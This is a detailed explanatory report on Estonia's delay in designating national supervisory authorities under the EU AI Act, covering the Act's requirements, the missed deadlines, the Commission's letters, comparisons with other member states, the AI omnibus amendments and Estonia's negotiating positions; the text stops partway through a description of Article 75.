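# The European Commission's criticism of Estonia's delay in implementing the AI Act

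## What the AI Act requires each member state to set up

In November 2026 the European Commission criticised Estonia for its delay in implementing the AI Act and called on it to set up national supervision quickly, Estonia's public broadcaster reported in *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* (ERR News). Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister of justice and digital affairs, replied that the work was under way and that one central supervisor for the whole EU would be best.

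The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for systems in uses or products it lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, and sets transparency rules for certain others. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies use to build other products. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those models and a limited set of AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The 27 member states are responsible for supervising all other AI systems, so each needs an authority to do this.

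### A regulation and an implementing law

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, unlike a directive, which sets a goal that each state must write its own law to reach. A company in Tallinn has therefore had to respect the Act's bans since 2 February 2025, regardless of any delay by the Estonian government and whether or not the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, has voted on the subject.

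The AI Act refers throughout to the "market surveillance authority" of a member state but does not name the Estonian one. Estonia has to choose that body, pay for it and give its officials powers that fit Estonian procedure, including rules on how they open a case, who decides on a fine and which court hears the appeal. The national act that settles these matters is the implementing law. It does not need to add any duties for companies, because the AI Act already imposes them.

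Other EU laws use the same arrangement, and states fall behind on those too. The EU Deforestation Regulation, which covers goods linked to forest loss, required every state to name a competent authority by 30 December 2023. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission has opened legal proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to do so. Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity except rubber.

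### The authorities

In *The AI Act* (2024), the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner counted 88 responsibilities for member states and their authorities in the Act's original text. Article 70 contains the core of them. The AI omnibus, an amending regulation, changed only that article's eighth paragraph, on guidance to smaller firms. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

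Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, each member state must establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, known collectively in the Act as national competent authorities.

Some high-risk AI systems need an outside assessment before sale. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out these assessments, but does not test AI systems itself. An approved organisation becomes a "notified body" once the authority has informed the Commission and the other member states of its approval, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A state can hand the vetting of these organisations to its national accreditation body, which already does similar work for other products.

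A market surveillance authority deals with systems already on sale or in use, and most of what people would call supervision falls to it. The amended Article 79, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lays out the procedure:

1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate that system against all the Act's requirements.
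2. If the system fails, the authority orders the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. The company gets 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not act adequately, the authority restricts or prohibits the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For a banned practice the period is 30 days.

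Authorities in the other member states must then ensure suitable restrictions on the product in their own markets. One country's finding can therefore take a product off sale across the EU, so the other states have some interest in whether each country has an authority in place.

The authority gets full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its maker used to train and test it, as far as its tasks require. To get the source code, the authority must give reasons, must need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and must first have exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authority under Article 85.

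A state that names several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact. The public, other governments and the Commission can then contact that office without first working out which authority regulates what. The Commission publishes a list of these contact points.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, and to have adequate money, equipment and staff. The staff permanently available to them must collectively have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget, but it requires the same range of expertise from Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, as from Germany.

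Oversight of these requirements is fairly weak. Each state reviews its authorities' needs every year. It also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on their finances and staffing, and on whether it considered these adequate, and must report again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, on which every state has a seat, for discussion and "possible recommendations".

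States have a good deal of freedom in how they organise these roles. One body may perform both, provided that it stays impartial, and it can be an existing body, so Article 70 does not oblige Estonia to create a new agency. Zenner gives the example of Germany, where the government chose the national accreditation body as notifying authority and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, for market surveillance. The contact points in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* include a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection centre in Latvia and a communications regulator in Lithuania. Ireland put forward a government minister, which suggests that it reads the independence requirement as a rule about how an authority makes decisions rather than about its place in government.

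### The regulators that the Act presumes

Member states have less of that freedom in areas that already have a regulator. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out the rules, and how much choice they leave the state depends on the field.

Many goods that may contain AI, such as toys and medical devices, already fall under EU safety law, and each state has inspectors for them. For high-risk AI in products on the Act's main list (Section A of Annex I), those inspectors are the market surveillance authority. A state may choose another body "in appropriate circumstances", which the article does not define, as long as it ensures coordination with the sectoral inspectors. Where the product law has an equivalent procedure for dealing with dangerous goods, that procedure replaces the one in the AI Act.

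By default, the financial supervisor oversees AI used by banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms, but only where the AI is directly connected with the financial service. It would oversee a bank's model for deciding who gets a loan, while whichever authority covers hiring would presumably oversee the bank's software for sorting job applications. Here too, a state may choose another authority if coordination is ensured. Authorities that supervise banks within the euro area's common supervision system should also pass any relevant information to the European Central Bank.

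The rules are much stricter for biometric systems used in law enforcement and border management, other high-risk systems used in policing, migration and asylum, and high-risk systems used in the courts and democratic processes. For all of these, the state must designate either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions set for data protection supervisors in the EU's directive on police data. Those conditions include complete independence, which is a stricter standard than the general one in Article 70, and there is no exception for appropriate circumstances. This is presumably meant to stop a ministry that runs the police from appointing a subordinate office to inspect police software. Even an independent authority may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

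For the remaining high-risk uses, such as hiring or education, Article 74 presumes nobody, and the government picks.

Under the article, the existing product and financial regulators "shall be" the authorities in their fields, so Estonia was arguably never wholly without supervisors. This makes little practical difference, because the state must still tell the Commission who the authorities are and what each one does, and write the penalties.

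### Penalties and the bodies that protect rights

Article 99 contains the fines for which the AI Act is best known. The ceilings are already in the EU text:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties in the Act, including those on transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

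The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. The omnibus extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, which are somewhat bigger than medium-sized firms, except when they use a banned practice.

These are the maximum fines a national authority or court may impose, and Article 99 leaves the rest to the states. Each must lay down rules on penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may add warnings and other non-monetary measures. It must decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. It must also provide procedural safeguards and access to the courts. If only courts can impose fines under its legal system, it may keep that arrangement. Until a state adopts these rules, it has no procedure for imposing the fines of up to €35 million.

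Lawyers disagree about when the penalty rules were due. Member states had to notify the Commission of them "at the latest by the date of entry into application", and the Act has more than one such date. Zenner puts the deadline at 2 August 2025, while Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* puts it at 2 August 2026. Zenner's reading seems better because the chapter on penalties has applied since the earlier date. Both dates had passed by November 2026.

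Article 77 concerns a different group of institutions, those that already enforce fundamental rights under EU law, including the right to non-discrimination. Equality bodies are an example. Each member state had to identify its own by 2 November 2024, publish the list and send it to the Commission and the other states. Being listed does not itself give a body supervisory or enforcement powers. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government's guidance, notes that these must come from national legislation.

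The listed bodies gain access to information, and the omnibus changed how they get it. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 77*, let them request any documentation kept under the Act if they needed it for their mandate, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the amended *Article 77*, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must hand it over and, where necessary, obtain it from the company first. If the documentation does not show whether someone's rights were infringed, the bodies can ask the same authority to organise a technical test of the system. The change may well spare companies duplicate requests, but it leaves an equality body in a country with no market surveillance authority with nobody to send its request to.

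### Two August dates

Estonia missed one of the Act's deadlines in 2025, but press coverage of the case has tended to give only a later date. ERR News reported that the Act's oversight and enforcement provisions took effect in early August 2026, which is roughly right about the powers.

Member states had to have the authorities in place by 2 August 2025. Article 70 sets that date for publishing the authorities' contact details and for the first report on resources, but gives no date for designating the authorities. That date comes from Article 113, the Act's timetable. In the amended version in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the governance chapter, which contains Article 70, applies from 2 August 2025, as do the section on notifying authorities and most of the penalties chapter. Both the European Commission and Marcelin treat that day as the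 deadline for naming authorities.

Most of the supervisory powers took effect twelve months later, on 2 August 2026. Article 74, the procedure for risky systems and the right to complain are all in a chapter with no start date of its own, so the Act's general date applies. The page *Article 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives this date. A state that kept to the timetable therefore had a year to hire and train staff before their main powers began.

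The omnibus changed neither date. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. When the Commission complained, Estonia was about fifteen months late in naming its authorities, although counting from the 2026 date would give a delay of only about three months.

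## How Estonia and most other states missed the August 2025 deadline

Governments had a year from the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 to choose their authorities and get parliament to pass a law giving those authorities powers. Estonia had not publicly named any authority by the end of July 2025. Twelve other states had not done so either a week before the deadline, and twelve of the remaining fourteen had some kind of plan but no finished law.

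### Estonia's preparations

Estonia probably met the earlier deadline of 2 November 2024 for listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a survey of how the 27 states were organising supervision, cites a May 2025 press report that only Italy and Hungary had failed to appoint theirs. The inference about Estonia rests on that report, not on a list of Estonian bodies. Listing these bodies was easier than naming supervisors, because a government could do it without deciding which regulator would supervise what.

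The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led AI policy until December 2024, and the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs took over in January 2025, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). The office sent the report to the Riigikogu on 30 May 2025, two months before the deadline.

Most of the report is about how public bodies use AI. The auditors surveyed 58 organisations, of which 48 replied and 20 had built their own AI systems. Most organisations rated the risk of their systems as low, and a few as high. Estonia had no authority under the AI Act to check these self-assessments.

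The auditors wrote that the justice ministry was preparing a national law to settle supervision and penalties under the AI Act. The ministry planned to submit a draft for approval in the second quarter of 2025. A separate bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how public bodies take decisions, was to reach the government during 2025. No changes to the Public Information Act were planned. The auditors hoped the new legislation would clarify what organisations may and may not do with AI. They listed the dates on which the AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems would apply, but not the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities.

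Estonia would almost certainly have missed the deadline even if the ministry had kept to this timetable. A draft finished at the end of June would have had about a month to pass through the other ministries, the government and three readings in the Riigikogu. The Riigikogu holds no ordinary sessions between the third Thursday of June and the second Monday of September. The plan may also have been out of date when the Riigikogu received it, since the auditors had completed their overview in December 2024.

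It is unclear whether the ministry met its own target. Pinto lists Estonia, as of 23 July 2025, among the states that were drafting a law or had drafted one but not sent it to parliament. No draft from that period appears to be public, nor does a statement of intent, the document with which an Estonian ministry normally starts work on a new law.

There also seems to be no public record of which regulators the ministry was considering. Two existing bodies were obvious candidates. The Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA) already checks products on the Estonian market, which is close to the role of a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The Data Protection Inspectorate (AKI) would meet the Act's stricter independence rules for high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts. Estonia could also have named both.

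Other governments disagreed about this choice. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that those authorities supervise high-risk systems and serve as the single point of contact in each state. Pinto found plans for fourteen states, some of them unofficial. Nine gave the data protection authority some market surveillance work, but only one made it the contact point. Five, including Germany, left it out altogether. Germany's data protection authorities called the decision a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The number of market surveillance authorities in these plans ranged from one to thirteen. Most states relied on existing regulators, but Spain and Poland chose to create bodies specifically for AI.

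### The Commission's letters of June and July 2025

Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, signed a letter to all 27 member states on 25 June 2025, a little over five weeks before the deadline. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, as the letter is titled, asked for three things by 2 August:

- the names of the national competent authorities and of the single point of contact
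- the first report on the authorities' money and staff
- the national rules on penalties and other enforcement measures

The third item is relevant to lawyers' dispute over when the penalty rules were due. Viola gave the same date for it as for the authorities, so the Commission evidently agreed with Zenner rather than Freshfields.

An annex set out what each notification should contain beyond the authority's name and address. The Commission asked for the scope of each authority's responsibilities and the provisions of national law that gave market surveillance authorities their powers. A state that had not designated its existing product inspectors or financial supervisor had to justify the decision and explain how the bodies would coordinate. For notifying authorities, the state had to show that the officials who approve an assessment organisation are not the ones who examined it.

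The annex also covered states whose laws would not be ready. Viola asked them to report:

1. the steps they had already taken towards adopting the law, and when
2. the steps still to come, and their timing
3. the date on which they expected to adopt it
4. anything foreseeable in their legislative, administrative or political situation that might affect that date

They were to answer much the same questions about the penalty rules. In other words, the Commission already expected some states to be late. Viola offered help from the Commission's staff and did not mention legal action. The covering e-mail called the letter a "courtesy reminder".

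Estonia's representation in Brussels forwarded the European Commission's letter to the justice ministry on 26 June and noted the deadline of 2 August. The ministry's register shows that it assigned the letter to Ott Velsberg in its AI and data unit, so the ministry knew what was due and when. If Estonia replied, the reply does not appear to be public. It would be useful because, in the letter's annex, the Commission asked for exactly the information that is missing about Estonia's preparations.

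A second letter followed on 28 July, five days before the deadline. In the European Commission's *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (2025), Kilian Gross of the AI Office asked governments to nominate representatives by 15 September to two new working groups of the European AI Board, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. Each state was to name one technical expert and a substitute for each group, and the first meetings were planned for early autumn.

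This posed a problem for states that had not named their authorities. The market surveillance group is also the formal cooperation group under the EU's general law on product inspections, and Gross pointed out that only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend its meetings. Gross nevertheless advised late states to nominate people provisionally from their "prospective" authorities, which let a future regulator start learning the work alongside its counterparts before it had any powers. A government could do this only if it knew which regulator it was likely to choose. Estonia's justice ministry registered the letter on 29 July, and there seems to be no public record of whom it nominated, if anyone.

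### How many states were ready

Several counts from these months put Estonia's delay in context. In May 2025, Kroet's *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* reported on a round-up by the broadcaster Euronews. The later figures come from Pinto's survey and from the Commission's list of contact points, which ECO News checked in September 2025 for *Portugal is not alone* and Marcelin checked in March 2026.

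| Date | What was counted | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Unclear which authority the state would name | At least half of 27 | Kroet |
| 23 July 2025 | No authority publicly announced | 13, including Estonia | Pinto |
| 23 July 2025 | No implementing law submitted to parliament | 21, including Estonia | Pinto |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities officially and legally designated | 2 | Pinto |
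| 3 September 2025 | Regulator on the Commission's list | 7 | ECO News |
| March 2026 | Contact point on the Commission's list | 8 | Marcelin |

Only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law on time. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills before their parliaments, but Romania's did not deal with the authorities, so the figure of 21 makes the member states' progress look slightly better than it was.

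Pinto relied on public documents, often in machine translation, so a government that had made its choice privately would count as having announced nothing. Several governments may have done this. An AI Office official told Kroet in May that about 95% of states had "certainly chosen the structure" they wanted and had begun appointing authorities. That would be all but one or two states, and would probably include Estonia. The official may have been too optimistic, since thirteen states had still announced nothing ten weeks later.

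A place on the Commission's list meant that a government had told the Commission which body to contact, not necessarily that the body could investigate or fine companies. In September the list had seven states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Of these, only Lithuania had legally designated its authorities by the deadline. Denmark had also done so but was not on the list.

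This weakens the most obvious excuse for Estonia, that it could not name anyone until the Riigikogu had passed a law. In late July, Latvia, Slovenia and Spain were at roughly the same legislative stage as Estonia, with a law in preparation but not yet in parliament, and all three were on the Commission's list by early September. Estonia could presumably have done the same. It would still have breached its other duties, but companies, the public and other countries' regulators would have known which office would be responsible.

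Finland was further along. The Finnish Government's implementing bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi*, names the national authorities, lets them impose sanctions and makes the transport and communications agency the contact point. It also amends four existing laws, including those on product surveillance, the financial supervisor and the energy regulator. Estonia would not necessarily need as many amendments, but the bill gives an idea of how much drafting implementation can require.

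### Why states were late

Pinto attributes the delays to three main causes, each with an example. In France, authorities reportedly took months to agree on how to divide the work. Luxembourg's government sent its bill to parliament months before the deadline, but parliament was still examining it on 2 August. Germany held an early election in 2025, and governments facing one often limit themselves to day-to-day business.

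The AI Office official similarly told Kroet that states with recent elections would probably be late, and that it was hard to predict how quickly parliaments would act. The official also described "intense discussions" in the AI Board about how to organise supervision. The freedom to choose one regulator or many seems to have delayed states, because ministries first had to agree on a model.

At the Board's meeting in late March 2025, most countries sent ministry officials, and only Denmark, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Romania sent national regulators. Even so, Greece, Portugal and Romania were among the thirteen states that had not announced an authority in July. Austria had prepared early by setting up an AI service centre within the company that supports its broadcasting and telecoms regulators, but it had still not announced a market surveillance authority, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing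 for enforcement* (2025).

Estonia does not seem to have given a public reason for the delay at the time, but the audit office's timetable suggests that the responsible ministry started the legislation too late. The transfer of AI policy from one ministry to another in the middle of the preparation year may also have slowed the work, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Elections are a poor explanation, because Estonia held no parliamentary election between the Act's entry into force and the deadline.

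### From the deadline to March 2026

An official source at Portugal's Ministry of State Reform told ECO News that the AI Board had moved its meeting from 18 September 2025 to 24 October because most states were behind schedule. The Commission had not confirmed this explanation when ECO News published it. The meeting's agenda included a review of each country's progress.

In an open letter that Pinto cites, the network EDRi and other digital rights groups called on the Commission to press governments to pass their laws and name authorities with enough resources. Pinto also warned that an authority cannot easily reorganise its teams or recruit for them until it knows its tasks, so a late decision delays the start of supervision.

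Some of the larger states made progress that autumn. By the time Pinto's survey came out on 20 October, Italy had adopted its law, France had announced a scheme with 17 market surveillance authorities, and Germany and Hungary had published drafts. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had grown only from seven states to eight.

Estonia still had no implementing law. Its government had meanwhile turned to the Commission's proposals to simplify EU digital rules, including the AI omnibus. Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), a letter from the Government Office to the Riigikogu, records that the government approved its negotiating positions on 12 February 2026.

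## How the AI Act was amended while Estonia had no implementing law

On 19 November 2025, three and a half months after the deadline for naming authorities, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the regulation now known as the AI omnibus. The Estonian government approved its positions on the proposal in February 2026. The Act was changing while Estonia still had to implement it, and Pakosta later used this to explain the delay.

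### Why the Commission proposed the AI omnibus

The Commission consulted companies, public bodies and governments during 2025. One public consultation that spring drew 718 replies, and a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital rules drew another 513 in September and October. The results appear in the European Commission's *Tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett* (2025), the Estonian version of the proposal. The consultations had revealed problems that could endanger the effective application of the Act's main provisions:

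- States were late in designating their national competent authorities and the organisations that assess high-risk systems.
- There were no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, and guidance and compliance tools were missing too.

The Commission warned that such delays could significantly raise costs for companies and public bodies and slow innovation. A harmonised standard gives companies a recognised technical way to meet a legal requirement. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate human oversight means. Delays in setting up national authorities presumably have a similar effect, since companies then have no approved organisation to assess their systems and no national office to ask about the rules.

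The Commission already considered delays by national governments one of the Act's main problems a year before it criticised Estonia. The Commission also missed a deadline of its own under the Act, which required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark complained about the delay later that month.

The proposal mainly addressed the missing standards, by tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of those standards. It also extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones and moved the supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office, which would reduce the work left for national authorities. The Commission estimated total savings of about €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

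### From the proposal to publication

Governments argued mainly about how to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed a flexible date that depended on when it confirmed that adequate standards and other support were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and twelve months after it to AI built into regulated products. Even without a decision, they would apply by 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

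Under this plan, a company could have had as little as six months' notice. Governments also disliked that the Commission alone would judge whether the support was adequate. By the time it circulated its second compromise text on 18 February 2026, the Council's presidency had dropped the flexible mechanism and made the two latest possible dates fixed.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the written replies of 21 member states, including Estonia. Most of those that commented on the dates for the high-risk duties preferred fixed ones. Austria instead wanted the duties to start as planned and only the penalties to come later. In the meantime, market surveillance authorities could give companies guidance or ask for corrections, which would have worked only in countries that had such an authority.

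The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the omnibus had to be in force before then. Finland warned in February that additions such as new prohibited practices would push adoption closer to August. Belgium supported the aim of a ban that Spain had proposed, but did not want it to delay the omnibus.

The Parliament voted on its own amendments on 26 March. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they still disagreed about AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. By 13 May they had a text, and the Council's representative promised in writing to accept it.

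The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. Two political groups had tabled rival amendments, but none passed. The final regulation is dated 8 July and, according to Cuatrecasas, was published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

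### What moved and what did not

| Rule | Original date | Date after the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments | 2 August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
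| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | General date unchanged |
| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Postponing the high-risk rules also allows more systems to be exempt from them. In the February draft, as in the original Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Spain objected that such systems would escape effective oversight and asked for all of them to comply by 2 August 2030. The draft set that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities. In Estonia, a few public bodies had rated their own AI systems as high-risk.

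The two new bans cover "nudification" apps and tools that produce child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that they apply later than the Act's other prohibitions, which have been in force since February 2025. The omnibus thus added to what national authorities must supervise while postponing much of their other work.

Governments disagreed about only one of the Act's transparency duties, which requires companies whose AI generates images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply. Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain asked to delete this grace period. Poland called the issue a red line because social media platforms, fact-checkers and regulators rely on such marks to find manipulated content. As a fallback,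 it suggested applying the duty from November 2026, with penalties from February 2027. Newer generators and the Act's other transparency duties were not in dispute, and the date for them remained 2 August 2026.

Each state's authorities must set up at least one of the test environments, which the Act calls regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under official supervision before they sell it. Hungary argued that these would mainly be useful to makers of high-risk systems and should not have to open before the high-risk rules were settled. Hungary and Italy both asked for the same date as those rules, 2 December 2027. They got part of what they wanted, which shows that the negotiators were willing to give late governments more time for at least one task.

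The amended timetable in Article 113 keeps the date of 2 August 2025 for naming authorities. An independent online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes to the Act and concludes that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. Estonia's duty to name its authorities therefore did not change in July 2026.

According to the second recital of the final text, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected because the preparation of standards was delayed and member states were late in setting up their governance and assessment frameworks. The Council of the EU's *Euroopa Parlamendi esimese lugemise tulemus* (2026) reproduces the text that the Parliament adopted. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers explain their reasons. They are not binding, but they guide how courts read a law.

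### Estonia's positions on timing

The Estonian government wanted the EU to agree quickly to postpone the high-risk rules. In the positions of 12 February, Riigikantselei told the Riigikogu that the Commission's digital proposals differed in urgency and effect. It said the EU should first settle the questions that directly affected legal certainty and the timely application of the rules, above all the new date for the high-risk rules.

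Estonia wanted a later date so that the Commission would have more time to produce standards and guidance, and public bodies and companies would then have enough time to adapt to them. It asked for fixed dates so that everyone could plan, and repeated this in its written comments to the Council later that month, writing that deadlines "must be clear and fixed, rather than flexible". It also proposed a sentence obliging the Commission to deliver the standards, specifications and guidelines early enough to leave time for adjustment before the new deadlines.

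Estonia's requests were reasonable, and it got the fixed dates. The requests all concerned the rules for companies and public bodies that make or use AI, and the Commission's preparations for those rules. Estonia did not ask for more time to set up its own supervision, and did not mention in its positions that it had missed the deadline for doing so.

Several of Estonia's other positions nevertheless presupposed an Estonian authority. Estonia wanted the AI Office to leave supervision to member states where they could reasonably do it themselves. It would support an EU-level test environment if this added to the national ones without duplicating them, for instance by testing systems that operate across borders. Estonia could not yet set up its own under the Act, because that was a job for its competent authorities.

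The change to Article 77 makes equality bodies and similar institutions request documents from a market surveillance authority, which Estonia did not have. Estonia supported the change, provided that it did not limit those institutions' own supervisory powers, because it would encourage the authorities to cooperate and spare companies repeated requests.

Latvia argued that if the bodies could get information only through market surveillance authorities, they would face delays and filtered information, and would depend on those authorities' capacity. It proposed that the bodies keep any power they already had to request information directly from companies. Austria thought the change would not simplify matters for companies, since they would always have to deal with two authorities instead of one.

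Estonia also commented on the draft's penalty rules, which required states to consider the interests and economic viability of smaller firms when imposing penalties. It considered this requirement superfluous because the Act already required proportionate penalties, and proportionality covers the size of the firm. This was a reasonable comment on the drafting, but Estonia had not yet adopted its own penalty rules.

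Estonia also asked the presidency to specify the "certain implementation challenges" mentioned in the draft's third recital, because someone who had not worked on implementing the Act would find the passage hard to follow. The previous recital already listed the main challenges, including delays in designating national authorities.

Estonia described all of these comments as initial thoughts and noted that its parliament had not yet finished scrutinising the proposal. The government's final position came on 4 June, ahead of a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. According to Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad Euroopa Liidu transpordi, telekommunikatsiooni ja energeetika nõukogu* (2026), Estonia supported the compromise as a whole and did not object to the dates. Its only regret was that machinery would not stay entirely within the scope of the AI Act. It feared that separate rules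 for each sector would fragment the law and endanger common EU standards.

### The German suggestion

In its February comments on Article 113, Germany suggested extending the deadline "for determining national supervisory structures". As an alternative, it suggested a standstill period before the Commission started infringement procedures, its legal action against states that break EU law.

Postponing the deadline would have given a state that missed it in August 2025 more time to comply, and until the new date the Commission could hardly have pressed that state to name its authorities. A standstill would have left the duty and the breach in place but removed the threat of a court case for some months.

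Ireland asked for "further consideration" of the suggestion. Neither country was a neutral party, since both had missed the August 2025 deadline themselves.

The German idea had a fair argument behind it. Most of a market surveillance authority's detailed work under the Act will concern high-risk systems, and the omnibus was about to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. If companies got more time because the preparations were late, governments could ask for the same. Many states were also still arguing over which regulators to choose, and a rushed choice might be hard to reverse.

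The argument against a later deadline seems stronger. Some of the Act's bans had applied since February 2025, and the transparency duties were due to apply in August 2026, so the authorities had work to do well before the high-risk rules took effect. They also needed the preparation time allowed by the original timetable. Above all, the Commission had named delays in setting up authorities as one of the causes of the problem, and a later deadline would have made the delay lawful without starting supervision any sooner.

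Germany's suggestion would have helped Estonia more than most states, but there is no sign that Estonia supported it. Estonia's comments on the same article in the same round covered only standards and the high-risk dates. It probably had the chance to respond, because Ireland's comments refer to the suggestion, which must have circulated before the replies came in. Germany had sent a position paper in October 2025 and written comments in January 2026. Apart from Ireland, no state took up the suggestion in its general comments or its comments on Article 113.

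The proposal for a later deadline failed, and the amended Article 113 keeps the old date. The reason is not clear from the public documents. One likely reason is that many governments wanted a narrow bill that could pass before August. Denmark, for example, wrote that the main objective should remain a targeted extension of deadlines for the high-risk rules. The standstill would not have needed an amendment, because the Commission decides for itself when to open an infringement procedure. If the Commission privately promised a standstill, no record appears to be public.

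### Whether Estonia had reason to wait

According to the government's explanatory memorandum to the February positions, the future implementing law would have to reflect the amendments once work on it began. This implies that drafting had not started by February 2026, six months after the deadline, although the ministry had planned to submit a draft by the end of June 2025. Either the ministry had stopped work or its preparations had never produced a text.

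Waiting for the omnibus had some advantages, since a small ministry that drafts a law under rules that are about to change may have to do the work twice. The amendments affected several matters an Estonian law would have to cover, including the division of work with the AI Office and the handling of requests from rights bodies. Italy, which had adopted its law by October 2025, may need to revise it.

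But the omnibus cannot explain the whole delay. The Commission proposed it after Estonia had already missed the August 2025 deadline to designate an authority. None of the amendments helped Estonia choose a regulator, and Estonia could have given the Commission a contact point during the negotiations, before its law was finished, as other states had done.

The uncertainty also ended before July. The agreed text was available by 13 May 2026, and the Parliament adopted it a month later. From late spring, the ministry could therefore have based its draft law on provisions that were very unlikely to change.

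## What has gone unsupervised in Estonia since August 2026

Estonia apparently had no authority in place to use the AI Act's supervisory powers when most of them took effect on 2 August 2026. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine member states that had designated both kinds of authority, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had designated none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. In November the Commission was still calling on Estonia to set up supervision.

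The gap in supervision mainly concerns Estonian organisations that use AI and Estonian companies that build products on other firms' models. The AI Office supervises some AI for the whole EU, including Estonia, and Estonian regulators can apply older laws to some of the rest.

### How Article 75 divides the work

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models also began on 2 August, and they do not depend on Estonia having an authority. The Office first used them on 29 August, according to Mondaq, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to model developers and covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

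AI systems are the products that people actually use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under the amended Article 75, in the text reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for two groups of them:

1. systems based on a general-purpose AI model "where the model and the system are developed by the same provider", or by companies in the same group
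2. systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under the EU's Digital Services Act

The first group has four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices
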